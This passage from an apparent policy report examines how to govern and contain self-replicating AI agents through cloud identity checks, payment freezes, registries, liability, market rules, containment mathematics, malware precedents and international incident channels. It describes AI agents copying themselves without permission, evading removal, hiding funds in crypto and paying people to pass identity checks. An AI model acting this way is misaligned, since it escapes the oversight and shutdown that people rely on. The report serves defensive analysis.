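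The laws also apply mainly to very large models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, and California's threshold is 10^26. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model with 27 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 4.9 × 10^24 calculations, about half the EU threshold and a twentieth of California's. A model of that size copied itself across four countries in Palisade's test. The Commission can designate smaller models individually, but it would first have to identify them, and small models are improving quickly.

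A developer's best chance to prevent harm is before it publishes the weights. Testers could fine-tune the model for replication and give it a good harness, since someone else will probably do so later. If the model passes, the result holds only for the tools and methods available at the time, and nobody can recall the model when better ones appear.

Breaking into a computer is a crime in most countries, whether a person or an AI agent does it, and prosecutors could charge someone who deliberately released a replicator. The threat of prosecution may deter people, but a conviction doesn't stop copies that are already running. Someone would still have to cut off the copies' access to computing hardware and money, for example through the checks that cloud companies run on their customers.

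## Rules on access to computing, money and identity

An AI agent that gets around every rule on copying still needs a machine to run on and a way to pay for it. Cloud companies, payment firms and marketplaces can therefore slow an AI population without knowing how it copies itself. The hypothetical agent described earlier earns $12 a day, spends $10, needs $60 to set up a copy and lasts 90 days. It makes three copies in that time, so its *R* is 3. A rule stops these agents from multiplying if it cuts their earnings, raises their costs or shortens their lives enough to push *R* below 1.

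### Customer checks by cloud providers

Banks have long had to identify their customers, a duty called "know your customer". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the same duty for large cloud companies. Anyone who wanted computing above a set threshold would have to prove their identity, and the provider would log their use and report suspicious activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a version in which providers also ask who ultimately owns the customer and what the computing is for. They could add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning near the threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

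These thresholds suit companies that train huge models, and most agents would fall far below them. One Nvidia H100 chip running at 400 trillion calculations a second does about 1.3 × 10^22 in a year. Four hundred agents with one chip each would use about half of the 10^25 calculations at which the EU presumes systemic risk in a year.

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule that would reach smaller customers, but only foreign ones. It would require US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign persons who open or keep accounts. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*, the rule would also bind foreign resellers, and providers would have to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. An agent with no owner has no nationality, so a provider that didn't check every customer could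 easily miss it. In 2026, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an archive of AI policy, still listed the rule as proposed, though it relied on a copy from March 2025.

US export law fills little of this gap. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind its AI Diffusion Rule, and National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that no export control would then restrict renting out cloud computing as such. A provider may still need a licence if it knows that a customer will train AI models for parties based in China or certain other countries, as Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains. That requirement is aimed at military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction rather than at an agent that rents a server to run an existing model.

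Customer checks take providers time and require honest customers to give up some privacy. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports the objection that such checks conflict with privacy law. A customer refused by one provider can also go to another, or split its work among several.

An agent could also pay a person to pass the check. Qu and colleagues point to RentaHuman, a site where agents can already hire people for jobs in the physical world. If someone will open a cloud account for $30, a copy costs $90 instead of $60 and takes 45 days instead of 30 to pay for, so *R* falls from 3 to 2. To push *R* below 1, a false identity would have to cost more than $120. Providers would also have to limit how many machines one identity can rent, or a lineage could spread that cost over hundreds of copies.

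### Banks, exchanges and stablecoins

US banks must collect enough information to form a reasonable belief about who each customer is. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) compare this duty to the task of connecting each AI agent to a responsible person. But an agent can avoid banks by keeping its money in a cryptocurrency wallet. Qu and colleagues note that nobody can disable such a wallet at the network level.

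The US and the EU both require exchanges, which swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, to identify their customers. Since the end of 2024, EU exchanges have also had to send the names of the payer and recipient with each transfer. These checks catch an agent only when it cashes out. Some services, including the model reseller OpenRouter, accept cryptocurrency directly, so an agent could earn and spend it without using an exchange.

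The companies that issue stablecoins have more power over it. A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount, usually one dollar. The two largest issuers, Tether and Circle, can freeze the tokens in a particular wallet and have often done so for the police. The US GENIUS Act of 2025, which takes effect no later than January 2027, requires issuers to have this ability. Bitcoin has no issuer, so an agent could hold its savings in Bitcoin instead. The value of $100 in savings might change by a few dollars a day, which is small compared with the swings in the agent's earnings in the earlier example.

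Freezing an agent's money also doesn't delete the agent. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), which speculates about agents that outlive their owners, points out that anyone can revive a bankrupt agent with a small amount of money. But the agent still depends on whoever runs its servers, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) criticises projects that claim a wallet alone makes an agent autonomous.

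### Identifiers and registration

Governments register births and deaths and issue people the numbers and documents that courts, employers and banks rely on. Hadfield and Koh observe in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that nothing similar exists for AI agents. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in "IDs for AI Systems" (2024). Each running instance of an AI system would have an identifier, which anyone dealing with the instance could use to look up facts such as its safety certificates or whom to contact to shut it down.

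Companies could introduce such a system without a law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an organisation that admits only registered agents and checks what each agent's owner has authorised it to do. If an agent asks for something outside its authority, the organisation refuses or refers the request to the owner. If the owner withdraws the authority, the agent's credential stops working. Each organisation that adopts this rule puts pressure on its trading partners to register their agents.

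Arbel and colleagues want a public registry that lists each entity through which agents act, with its owner and the public half of its cryptographic key. The agent signs each request with the private half, and the other party checks the signature in milliseconds, much as a web browser checks that it has reached the right site. An agent can also give its helpers limited permissions, such as reading network settings without changing them or spending up to $100.

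Registration identifies agents that trade openly. It does little to stop an agent that steals a registered agent's key, or one whose customers don't ask for a credential. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) mentions the stronger option of making transactions with unregistered agents illegal. That would give sellers a reason to check credentials, but people would then have to register even harmless homemade agents. No country had such a general registry or ban in late 2026. The EU's planned database of high-risk AI systems would list products, not their running copies, so it could not show that a population of agents was growing.

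### Who pays for the damage

Courts don't treat an AI agent as a legal person, so anyone it harms has to sue the people or companies behind it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice from its chatbot. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product-liability case over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the developers of a chatbot. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly counts software as a product.

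Liability gives owners and deployers a reason to supervise their agents, but its effect depends on finding a defendant who can pay. Qu and colleagues also warn that an agent's descendants may behave so differently from the original that a court would struggle to connect the harm to the original developer. A US federal appeals court has already ruled on software that nobody controls. In November 2024 it held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers when it sanctioned parts of Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the origin of cryptocurrency, because code that nobody can own or change isn't property under the sanctions law.

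Some lawyers would therefore give agents a limited legal status. Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that AI systems run and identifiable people own. It could own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. Any action carrying its digital certificate would count as the company's own, even if a helper had exceeded its instructions. Owners would normally lose no more than their stake, but courts could reach their other assets if they committed fraud or left the company with too little money.

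The A-corp is meant to influence the agents as well as their owners. Agents need money and computing to achieve almost any goal, so the threat of losing an A-corp's assets gives them a reason to obey the law. Arbel and colleagues expect competition to strengthen this effect, because A-corps that hand control to agents with conflicting goals will waste their money and fail. But this selection favours A-corps whose agents have compatible goals, which may not be harmless, since an A-corp that harms people without getting caught keeps its money and grows.

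They also expect companies that sell computing to prefer registered customers, because courts will enforce contracts with them. It would then be hard to find a host for a stolen copy of a model's weights. This seems optimistic, since a host that is paid in advance hardly needs a court. Hosts would have to face a penalty for selling to unregistered agents.

An agent with few assets also has little to lose. If it holds $300 and can cause $10,000 of damage, a court can take at most $300 from it. Qu and colleagues suggest compulsory insurance or a bond, together with continuing liability for people who help to deploy the agent or profit from it. They warn that full legal personhood for agents could shield these people. Suppose insurance for $10,000 of damage costs 5 per cent a year, or $1.37 a day. The example agent's daily surplus then falls from $2 to $0.63, it needs 95 days to pay for a copy,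 and *R* falls to just under 1. Harmless agents would pay the same premium unless insurers could tell them apart from harmful ones.

Other lawmakers want to keep agents out of the legal system. Idaho and Utah forbid legal personhood for AI, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property or running companies. Such laws can prevent an agent from enforcing a contract, but they can't stop it from using a wallet's key. An agent could also act through an ordinary company. Arbel and colleagues note that Delaware and Wyoming don't require a limited liability company's founding documents to name its owners, and that the federal government currently exempts companies formed in the US from reporting their owners. They cite the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who argues that software could already control such a company through private agreements. Requiring companies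 to disclose their owners would close much of this gap without giving AI any new legal status.

### An agent with no owner

Suppose that the owner of the example agent dies, and nobody else knows the agent exists. It writes articles for customers who pay in stablecoins, rents a server from a host that accepts them, and calls a leading model through a reseller. The parties that could intervene would see quite different things:

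| Party | What it would see | What it could do | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider or reseller | Every request, under one account | Close the account | Misuse in the requests, or a false identity |
| Cloud host | A paying customer's server | Switch off the server | A failed identity check, a complaint or a court order |
| Stablecoin issuer | Payments to and from the wallet | Freeze the balance | Usually a police request or court order naming the wallet |
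| Crypto exchange | Nothing until the agent cashes out | Refuse the exchange | Missing identity or suspicious payments |
| Registry | Nothing unless a customer checks | Revoke a credential | Proof that the registered owner is dead |
| Court | Nothing until someone sues | Order others to act | Proof of harm and of who controls the server or wallet |

The model provider or reseller would probably notice first, though an agent that sells harmless articles and pays on time might not attract attention. Malicious users depend on these services too. A suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in a spying campaign against about thirty targets. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) develops a way to trace an agent through the account under which a provider logs its requests. In the example, the trace leads to a dead person's account, which is useless for a lawsuit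 but enough for the provider to cut off the agent's access to its model.

If an AI system ran an open-weight model on its own server, no model provider would see its requests, and the host would be best placed to notice it. But a steady load on one server is ordinary, and according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains*, even misuse that needs a lot of computing may not always stand out. The host could detect a missing identity much more easily than a strange pattern of computing.

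An agent that pays its own costs but can't yet move to another host depends on its current one, and Qu and colleagues call this dependence the agent's choke point. The host could stop the agent immediately, however much money it had. Freezing the agent's wallet would take longer to stop it if it had paid its rent in advance.

Once an agent copies itself, hosts have to remove copies faster than the lineage makes new ones. If each copy makes another every 30 days, and finding and removing a copy takes 45 days on average, *R* is 1.5 and the lineage keeps growing. Copies that share one wallet are easier to stop, because a single freeze cuts off their funds. Qu and colleagues conclude that central control can make such agents rarer but can't rule them out.

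### Changing what competition rewards

Market rules affect which agents do best among those that get past the access rules. In the earlier example of the ten-cent safety check, careful agents survived if buyers could recognise them, or if every seller had to pay for the check. A marketplace could help buyers recognise careful agents by testing a random sample of finished work and releasing payment only if the sample passes. Testing costs money on every job, and the part of the work that the test doesn't cover may still be bad.

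Reputation is cheaper because it uses work that agents have already done. Tomašev and colleagues describe digital credentials that one party signs and an agent carries, so that later customers can verify them. For example, a marketplace could certify that an agent has completed 1,000 jobs, and a regulator could revoke the certificate after a serious offence. Suppose a good record lets an agent earn an extra $10 a day, and building a new record takes 30 days. Losing the record would then cost the agent $300, which would deter any fraud that brings in less than that, provided the marketplace always catches it.

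This deterrent disappears if an agent can transfer its record to a copy or buy another agent's record. The signatures prove only who issued the credential. A lineage could set up its own marketplace and issue favorable credentials to its own copies, so buyers still have to decide which issuers to trust.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving credit to every agent in a chain whose work contributed to the result. An agent that checks sources for a writer would share the reward for an accurate article, which makes careful work more profitable even when the final customer never sees it. Someone would still have to measure how much each agent contributed, and agents that scored well would multiply even if the measure was wrong.

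### Separate economies for agents

Tomašev and colleagues use "sandbox economy" for a set of markets in which AI agents trade with each other. Such an economy can arise by design or by accident, and its boundary with the human economy can be more or less permeable. They expect current trends to produce a large, accidental and very permeable sandbox economy, in which problems among agents would quickly affect people. As a warning, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably helped cause a sudden collapse in US share prices.

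A deliberate sandbox could have its own currency, with limits on exchanging it for dollars. If agents could take out at most $10,000 a day in total, a fraud inside the sandbox could drain no more than that per day through the exchange. The operator could also sell a fixed amount of computing for the agents' currency. More copies would then compete for the same computing, as Ray's programs did for processor time in Tierra, so the operator would limit the population by choosing how much to sell.

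Tomašev and colleagues adapt a scheme from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin in which every user gets an equal budget of the currency, and their agents use it to bid for computing and other resources. The budget has to belong to the user and not to the agent, or anyone could get a larger share by copying their agent. Tomašev and colleagues therefore discuss "proof of personhood", which shows that an account belongs to a unique human being, for instance through an iris scan. People may reasonably object to having their eyes scanned before an agent can do everyday tasks for them, such as booking a hotel.

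A completely sealed economy would be useless, as Tomašev and colleagues admit, because its agents have to do something for people outside it. But a company that lets its agents deal freely with customers may win business from companies that keep theirs inside. No single company can prevent this, so a real boundary would need a law or a firm agreement between the main platforms. In late 2026, deliberately designed economies of this kind existed only as proposals and small experiments.

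### Ostrom's rules for shared resources

Agents can ruin a shared resource, as when thousands of them email strangers to ask for work. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how fishing villages and farmers avoid this without a central owner. She found eight features common to arrangements that last: clear limits on who may use the resource, rules that suit local conditions, a say for the users, monitoring, penalties that start small, cheap ways to settle disputes, respect from outside authorities, and several layers of organisation for large systems.

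*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies these principles to companies that use AI agents. It illustrates penalties that start small with a prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each choose whether to cooperate with the other or defect. Both serve one year in jail if they cooperate and two years if they defect. If only one defects, that suspect goes free and the other serves three years. Defecting saves a suspect one year, whatever the other does. Harré adds a penalty of λ × *k* years for each defection, where *k* is the number of times that suspect has already defected and λ sets the severity. After three defections, the penalty for another is 1.2 years if λ is 0.4, which is more than the year saved.

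Maine lobster fishers use penalties like this. According to Harré, an intruder first gets a verbal warning, then finds their traps tampered with or destroyed, and may finally lose access to the area. A platform could similarly warn an agent that sends too many emails, then slow it down, and then remove it. But a new copy of the agent would start with *k* at zero unless the platform kept the count for the whole lineage or its owner.

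Harré also uses multi-level selection, the idea that selection can act on groups as well as on their members. He writes Price's equation for a population in groups as

average fitness × change in average trait = Cov(group fitness, group trait) + average of Cov(member fitness, member trait)

The first term on the right compares groups with each other, and the second compares members within each group. If honest agents do worse than others in their group but honest groups grow faster, the two terms have opposite signs.

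In an invented example, two marketplaces have 100 agents each. The strict one has 80 honest agents and attracts customers, so an honest agent there leaves 1.4 copies on average and a cheat leaves 1.6. The lax one has 20 honest agents and is losing customers, so an honest agent there leaves 0.7 copies and a cheat leaves 0.8. The honest share falls in both, from 80 to 78 per cent in the strict marketplace and from 20 to 18 per cent in the lax one. But across the two combined it rises from 50 to 57 per cent, because the strict marketplace grows while the lax one shrinks.

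The gain lasts only while the marketplaces differ. Once nearly all agents are in the strict one, cheats continue to spread there and nothing offsets them. Agents that copy themselves freely from one marketplace to the other would remove the difference sooner. Ostrom's monitoring and penalties can make cheating less profitable within each marketplace.

These rules also cost money. In Harré's model, a set of rules spreads among companies according to the performance it brings minus the cost of running it. Rules that protect outsiders can fail to spread unless a government imposes them on everyone. His evidence is a handful of case studies. In one, Amazon eventually abandoned a scheduling system that gave workers less than eight hours between shifts. The cases fit Ostrom's principles, but Harré picked them to illustrate the theory, and none involves agents that copy themselves without an employer's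 permission.

### An order that AI systems have reasons to defend

Some people who share Krueger's expectation of a diverse AI ecosystem doubt that anyone could police it from outside. They favor an order that protects the interests of many kinds of AI systems as well as people, so that each has a reason to help defend it. Its members would act together against any system that attacked another. Ideally, the order would survive as its members rewrote themselves.

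The idea resembles collective security between countries. The logic of repeated dealings supports it up to a point, because a system with property and a secure future has more to lose from breaking the rules than one that expects to be deleted next week. But selection can favour members that enjoy the protection without helping to provide it. If defending the order uses resources that would otherwise have produced 2 per cent more copies per generation, freeloaders would grow from 1 per cent of the population to half in about 230 generations, or under eight months if a generation takes a day. The members can prevent this by detecting and excluding freeloaders, but detection also uses resources.

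Copying also makes it hard to decide whose interests count. A lineage could gain votes by copying itself if each copy had a vote, or by splitting into many lineages if each lineage had one. Promises are also hard to rely on, because a system that agrees to the order today may have a very different successor next month. An A-corp would partly solve this, since it would keep its debts and contracts while the AI systems inside it changed.

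Nobody has tested such an order, and in late 2026 no law gave AI systems interests of their own to protect. People would also need enough power within it that AI systems would lose out by breaking promises to them. People have that power now because they control the hardware, electricity and money that AI systems depend on, but they could lose it under an order that let AI systems own those things outright.

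## Containing a population that is already spreading

The rules described so far aim to stop AI systems from multiplying without permission. If these rules fail, defenders face copies already running on other people's machines. The population shrinks only while defenders remove copies faster than the copies make new ones.

### The containment threshold

Let each copy make *b* new copies a day on average, and let defenders remove copies at a rate *m*, the average number of removals per copy per day. The population then changes at the rate

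dN/dt = (b − m) × N

and the reproduction number is

R = b / m

This is the earlier formula in another form, because copies last 1/*m* days on average.

A one-off purge changes neither rate. In the earlier example, *R* is 2, copies last four days and the population doubles every 2.8 days. If defenders delete 99 per cent of the copies in one day and then go back to their old routine, the population recovers in about 18 days.

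Defenders can also lower *b* by protecting the machines that copies might move to. If copies reach potential hosts at random and defenders have protected a share *p* of them, the same share of copying attempts fails. *R* drops to *R* × (1 − *p*), which is below 1 if

p > 1 − 1/R

Defenders have to protect more than two-thirds of potential hosts if *R* is 3, but only a little over one-third if *R* is 1.5. Protecting hosts works well alongside removing copies sooner, since halving the life of each copy lowers *R* from 3 to 1.5 and so halves the share of hosts that need protection.

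A population shrinks much faster when *R* is well below the threshold than when it is just below it. Volný gives 133,000 copies as the capacity of a botnet the size of Kimwolf. If we again assume that copies last four days, a population of that size takes about 470 days to fall to a single copy when *R* is 0.9, and about 94 days when *R* is 0.5.

### Computers do not mix at random

The formula for *p* assumes that every copy is equally likely to reach every potential host. Epidemiologists call this random mixing, and it describes computer networks poorly. Home routers block most connections from outside, office computers mainly connect to each other, and a few servers connect to far more machines than most computers do.

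In a hypothetical network, 99 per cent of machines have 10 contacts each and 1 per cent have 1,000. A machine with 1,000 contacts is 100 times as likely to be reached as one with 10 and, once infected, can reach 100 times as many others. *R* therefore depends on the average of the squared number of contacts divided by the average number, which is about 507 here. Without the well-connected machines, that ratio would be 10 at most. Protecting the 1 per cent of machines with 1,000 contacts would therefore cut *R* about fiftyfold, whereas protecting a random 1 per cent would hardly change it.

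Clustered protection has the opposite effect. Suppose two-thirds of all devices are protected, all in offices, and the unprotected third are all in homes. If home devices mostly reach other home devices, *R* among them stays close to 3 and the copies keep spreading. Real protection is probably clustered like this, because an owner who secures one device tends to secure the rest.

Prompt-based replicators fit the formula worst, because they can run on almost any rented server but may all depend on the same two or three model providers.

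### Conficker and Mirai

Nobody has had to contain a population of AI replicators, so the best evidence comes from ordinary malware. Conficker, a worm that infected Windows computers, appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. By January 2009, estimates of the number of infected computers ranged from about 9 to 15 million.

Infected computers looked for new instructions at web addresses that changed daily. Microsoft, security companies and the operators of about 110 internet domains worked together to register or block those addresses before the worm's creators could use them. This largely took control away from them, but it didn't clean the computers. Hadi Asghari and colleagues at Delft University of Technology found in 2015 that nearly a million were still infected, six years after the takeover of the addresses. National clean-up centres had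 made no visible difference, and infections disappeared more slowly than people replaced old computers running Windows XP.

Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, infected cameras, routers and video recorders that still had their factory passwords. Manos Antonakakis and colleagues traced its growth in a 2017 study. It reached nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and later levelled off at between 200,000 and 300,000. In October, infected devices attacked the internet company Dyn, making Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach. The number of infected devices peaked at about 600,000 in November and had fallen to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

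Police found the three people who wrote Mirai, and they pleaded guilty in 2017. By then one of them had published its code, and other people have been releasing variants ever since. Restarting a device removed Mirai from its memory, but in laboratory tests an unprotected device could be reinfected within minutes. In the formula, restarting briefly raised *m* but did not change *b*.

Both botnets were controlled through a few servers, so defenders could make them much less dangerous without cleaning the infected devices in millions of homes. A weight-based replicator can operate without such servers because each copy can work out its next step from its own weights. Zhou and Freeman expect one to be hard to shut down because "there's no centralized point to shut off". The most successful countermeasure against Conficker would therefore not work against a replicator without central servers.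 Defenders would be left with the slow work of cleaning infected machines, which was still unfinished after six years in Conficker's case.

### What defenders can do

The measures below differ mainly in whether they act on the hardware a copy uses or on the services it buys.

| Measure | Weight-based replicators | Prompt-based replicators |
|---|---|---|
| Early detection | Good on monitored networks, poor in homes | Good if model providers search their logs |
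| Hardening cheap devices | Reduces the number of possible hosts | Helps little against copies on rented servers |
| Removing copies | Device by device | Server by server, through the hosting company |
| Closing accounts and payments | Little effect on stolen hardware | Stops any copy that loses its model |
| Filtering by network operators | Isolates infected homes | Possible, but the provider can act more precisely |
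| Defensive AI | Finds flaws and sorts alarms | Screens requests and links related accounts |

**Early detection** matters because defenders have limited staff. Suppose that the population from the first example starts with one copy and doubles every 2.8 days, and that a clean-up team can remove 1,000 extra copies a day. The team can stop the growth only if it starts before the population passes 4,000 copies, which happens on day 33. A team that starts on day 30 can eliminate the population, but one that starts on day 40 can't keep up, because it faces about 22,000 copies that add 5,500 more each day.

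Defenders can set up decoys, machines that do nothing except record who tries to break in. If one potential host in 10,000 is a decoy, the copies have an even chance of hitting one within about 6,900 attempts. If one attempt in ten succeeds, they will have made about 690 new copies by then, around day 23 in this example. This again assumes that copies choose targets at random.

Large model files also make a replicator easier to detect on a monitored network. GLM-5.2 takes up over a terabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, and sending it at 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours. SC Media's *Anthropic researchers demonstrate autonomous AI replication on IoT devices* notes that small models are harder to detect, especially if they spread slowly.

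A model provider is much better placed to find prompt-based replicators, because each copy sends the provider its instructions with its requests. After identifying one copy, the provider could search for similar instructions under other accounts.

**Hardening** means making devices harder to break into. Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords on new connected devices since April 2024. Such a law works slowly because it doesn't cover devices people already own. If owners replace a device every five years on average and every new one is secure, a third of devices are secure after two years and two-thirds after five and a half. Those are the shares needed to contain populations with an *R* of 1.5 and 3, respectively.

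The least secure devices may also be the last to improve. The TV boxes in Anthropic's demonstration were unbranded models without Google's security certification, and Volný reports that some such boxes are insecure when they leave the factory. Shops and online marketplaces could refuse to sell uncertified boxes, which would help more than again warning owners who don't know what is running on their televisions.

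**Removal** is simple on a rented server, because the hosting company can delete it. On hijacked devices, somebody has to reach each owner.

Splitting a model across cheap devices makes the model easier to disrupt. The 26-billion-parameter model in Anthropic's demonstration needed all 15 TV boxes at once. If defenders clean a random 5 per cent of the devices in a network of such 15-device groups, about 54 per cent of the groups lose at least one device (1 − 0.95^15) and stop until they replace what they lost.

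**Closing accounts** can stop a prompt-based replicator wherever its servers are. Governments have already cut off whole countries' access to hosted models. According to the newsletter TLDR AI (2026), the US administration halted all foreign use of Anthropic's most capable models in June, after Amazon researchers got one of them to provide information that could aid cyberattacks. Such a broad order also cuts off every legitimate foreign customer, so closing only the replicator's accounts does far less harm if they can be identified.

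Action by one provider may not be enough. If 80 per cent of the copies use one company's model and all of them stop, the remaining 20 per cent can make up the loss in 2.3 doublings, which take six and a half days in this example. Providers would have to share what they know quickly and keep blocking new accounts. Closing accounts and freezing wallets does little against a replicator that copies its own weights and runs on stolen hardware.

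**Filtering by network operators** has better evidence behind it than the other measures. An internet provider can quarantine an infected customer, so that the connection reaches only a page of instructions until the customer has dealt with the problem. In a 2019 study of 220 customers of one medium-sized provider, 92 per cent of those quarantined were free of the infection in 14 days. The Russian report *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) overstates this result by applying the figure to the whole Mirai botnet.

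The same study found that between 58 and 74 per cent of infections disappeared without any notice to the customer, and that emailing customers made no measurable difference. If infections ended at a steady rate over the 14 days, quarantine shortened the average infection from between 10 and 16 days to about five and a half. The same reduction would lower a replicator's *R* from 1.5 to between 0.5 and 0.8, or from 3 to slightly above 1 at best. Quarantine would probably do better, because it also stops a copy from spreading before the customer removes it. But it needs the cooperation of nearly every large provider, and a small provider has little reason to annoy its customers over a device that mostly harms other people.

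**Defensive AI** could speed up all of these measures. Models already find security flaws in large numbers, and they could sort through alarms faster than any team of people. But fixes don't help the many cheap devices that never get updates. Boudry expects well-behaved AI systems to hunt feral ones. The most tempting version would be a defensive program that spreads by itself and repairs what it finds.

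In 2003, someone released a worm called Welchia that deleted another worm, Blaster, and installed Microsoft's patch. Welchia also produced so much traffic that it disrupted the networks it was supposed to protect. A self-spreading AI system built for defense would carry the same risk, and defenders might also have to contain it later. Defensive systems that stay on machines whose owners have accepted them are slower but much safer.

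### Removal that selects for resistance

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's warning about imperfect control also applies to removal, because an incomplete clean-up can leave behind the copies that are hardest to remove. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports that they also compare the problem to pests becoming immune to pesticides. Rats are a good example because they are also invasive in much of the world. Farmers began using the poison warfarin around 1950, and by 1958 Scotland had resistant rats.

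A hypothetical example shows how easily defenders could fail to notice that a clean-up is favouring resistant copies. Suppose ten copies in a population of 10,000 have inherited a trait that makes them harder to remove. Each week every copy makes one more, and then defenders remove 95 per cent of the ordinary copies but only 40 per cent of the resistant ones. The number of ordinary copies falls by 90 per cent a week, while the number of resistant ones grows by 20 per cent. After four weeks, only about 22 copies are left, nearly all of them resistant. The defenders could reasonably report that the population had fallen by 99.8 per cent, but if they change nothing, it will reach about 131,000 a year after the clean-up began.

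Copies can survive a clean-up without being resistant to it. The last million Conficker infections were in places that clean-up programmes didn't reach, and nothing suggests that those copies of the worm differed from the rest. Removal breeds resistance only if the survivors have a trait that helped them survive and that their copies inherit. Defenders could check for such a trait by comparing the survivors' files with those of copies removed earlier, which is another use for lineage records.

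Eradicating invasive animals from an island is realistic only when people can remove them faster than they breed, even when few are left, put every breeding animal at risk, and prevent new arrivals. The last few animals are often the hardest to find, which makes it tempting to stop early. People removing self-replicating AI systems would face the same temptation when the remaining copies seem too few to justify more work.

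Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once because a bacterium that resists one will probably die from another. Similarly, suppose one AI copy in 1,000 can survive quarantine and, independently, one in 1,000 can survive a security update. In a population of 133,000, about 133 copies would survive either measure alone, but on average only 0.13 would survive both. If defenders use the measures months apart, copies that survive the first have time to multiply and change before the second.

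Combining two measures works less well if the copies can learn from each other how to survive, because the chance of surviving both would then be greater than one in a million. Mirai's population fell by five-sixths in about three months under very partial measures, so TechRadar's account goes too far in concluding that no partial measures will work. The comparison with resistance is a reason to act early, use several measures together and continue them after the numbers have dropped.

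In a passage that Cybernews quotes, Zhou and Freeman recommend making systems harder for replicators to spread through, but also preparing for a world where replicators "are here to stay".

### Across borders

A population of copies can cross a border in seconds, but a government's power to remove it usually ends at its own border. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted the spying program PlugX from about 4,200 computers, using a method developed by French police and the French company Sekoia. The FBI's court warrants covered only computers in the United States. Removing PlugX from computers elsewhere depended on the governments of those countries.

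Australia said that an agent from OpenAI, a US company, had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In that case, one company could stop the agent. If copies of an open-weight model were spreading through homes in forty countries, no company could stop them, and a warning would have to reach forty governments and many more internet providers.

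Most countries have a computer emergency response team that exchanges technical warnings with other teams, an arrangement that dates from the Morris worm of 1988. The United States and China have also tried to set up a direct channel for AI emergencies. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland at which the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern and turned the discussion to US export controls. Later that year, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. They resumed discussing an emergency channel in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

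In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which agree on the channel, though the US calls the technology "super intelligence" and China calls it AI. The White House gave no start date. It also did not specify which incidents would justify a warning or what information each side would share, as InfoCom's Greek-language report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out.

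The choice of trigger for a warning affects how far a replicator spreads before containment begins. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that a warning be sent when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A replicator that spreads quietly through TV boxes would meet Triolo's condition on the first day, but it might not meet Chan's until it had spread throughout the network. In the example with a doubling time of 2.8 days, the number of copies grows more than thirtyfold in two weeks.

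Triolo also points out that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. These reports would not cover a replicator that no company runs, unless internet providers and security researchers could report too. A useful warning would identify the model, the kinds of device affected and the countermeasures that had worked.

The channel was still unfinished in November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that the two countries "are establishing" it, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) also described the channel as under development. Neither government appears to have announced that it was in operation by the time the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. At that meeting, Xi Jinping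 called for coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said the same day that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

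Trump's opposition to global rules need not prevent an incident channel, which only requires the United States and China to warn each other. Political disputes could still interrupt it. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. The two countries have had an agreement on military safety at sea since 1998, but UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that its meetings stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed 20 months later. A replicator could spread widely during a pause that long, since even on the slow estimate given earlier it could fill a network the size of Kimwolf in about 15 weeks.
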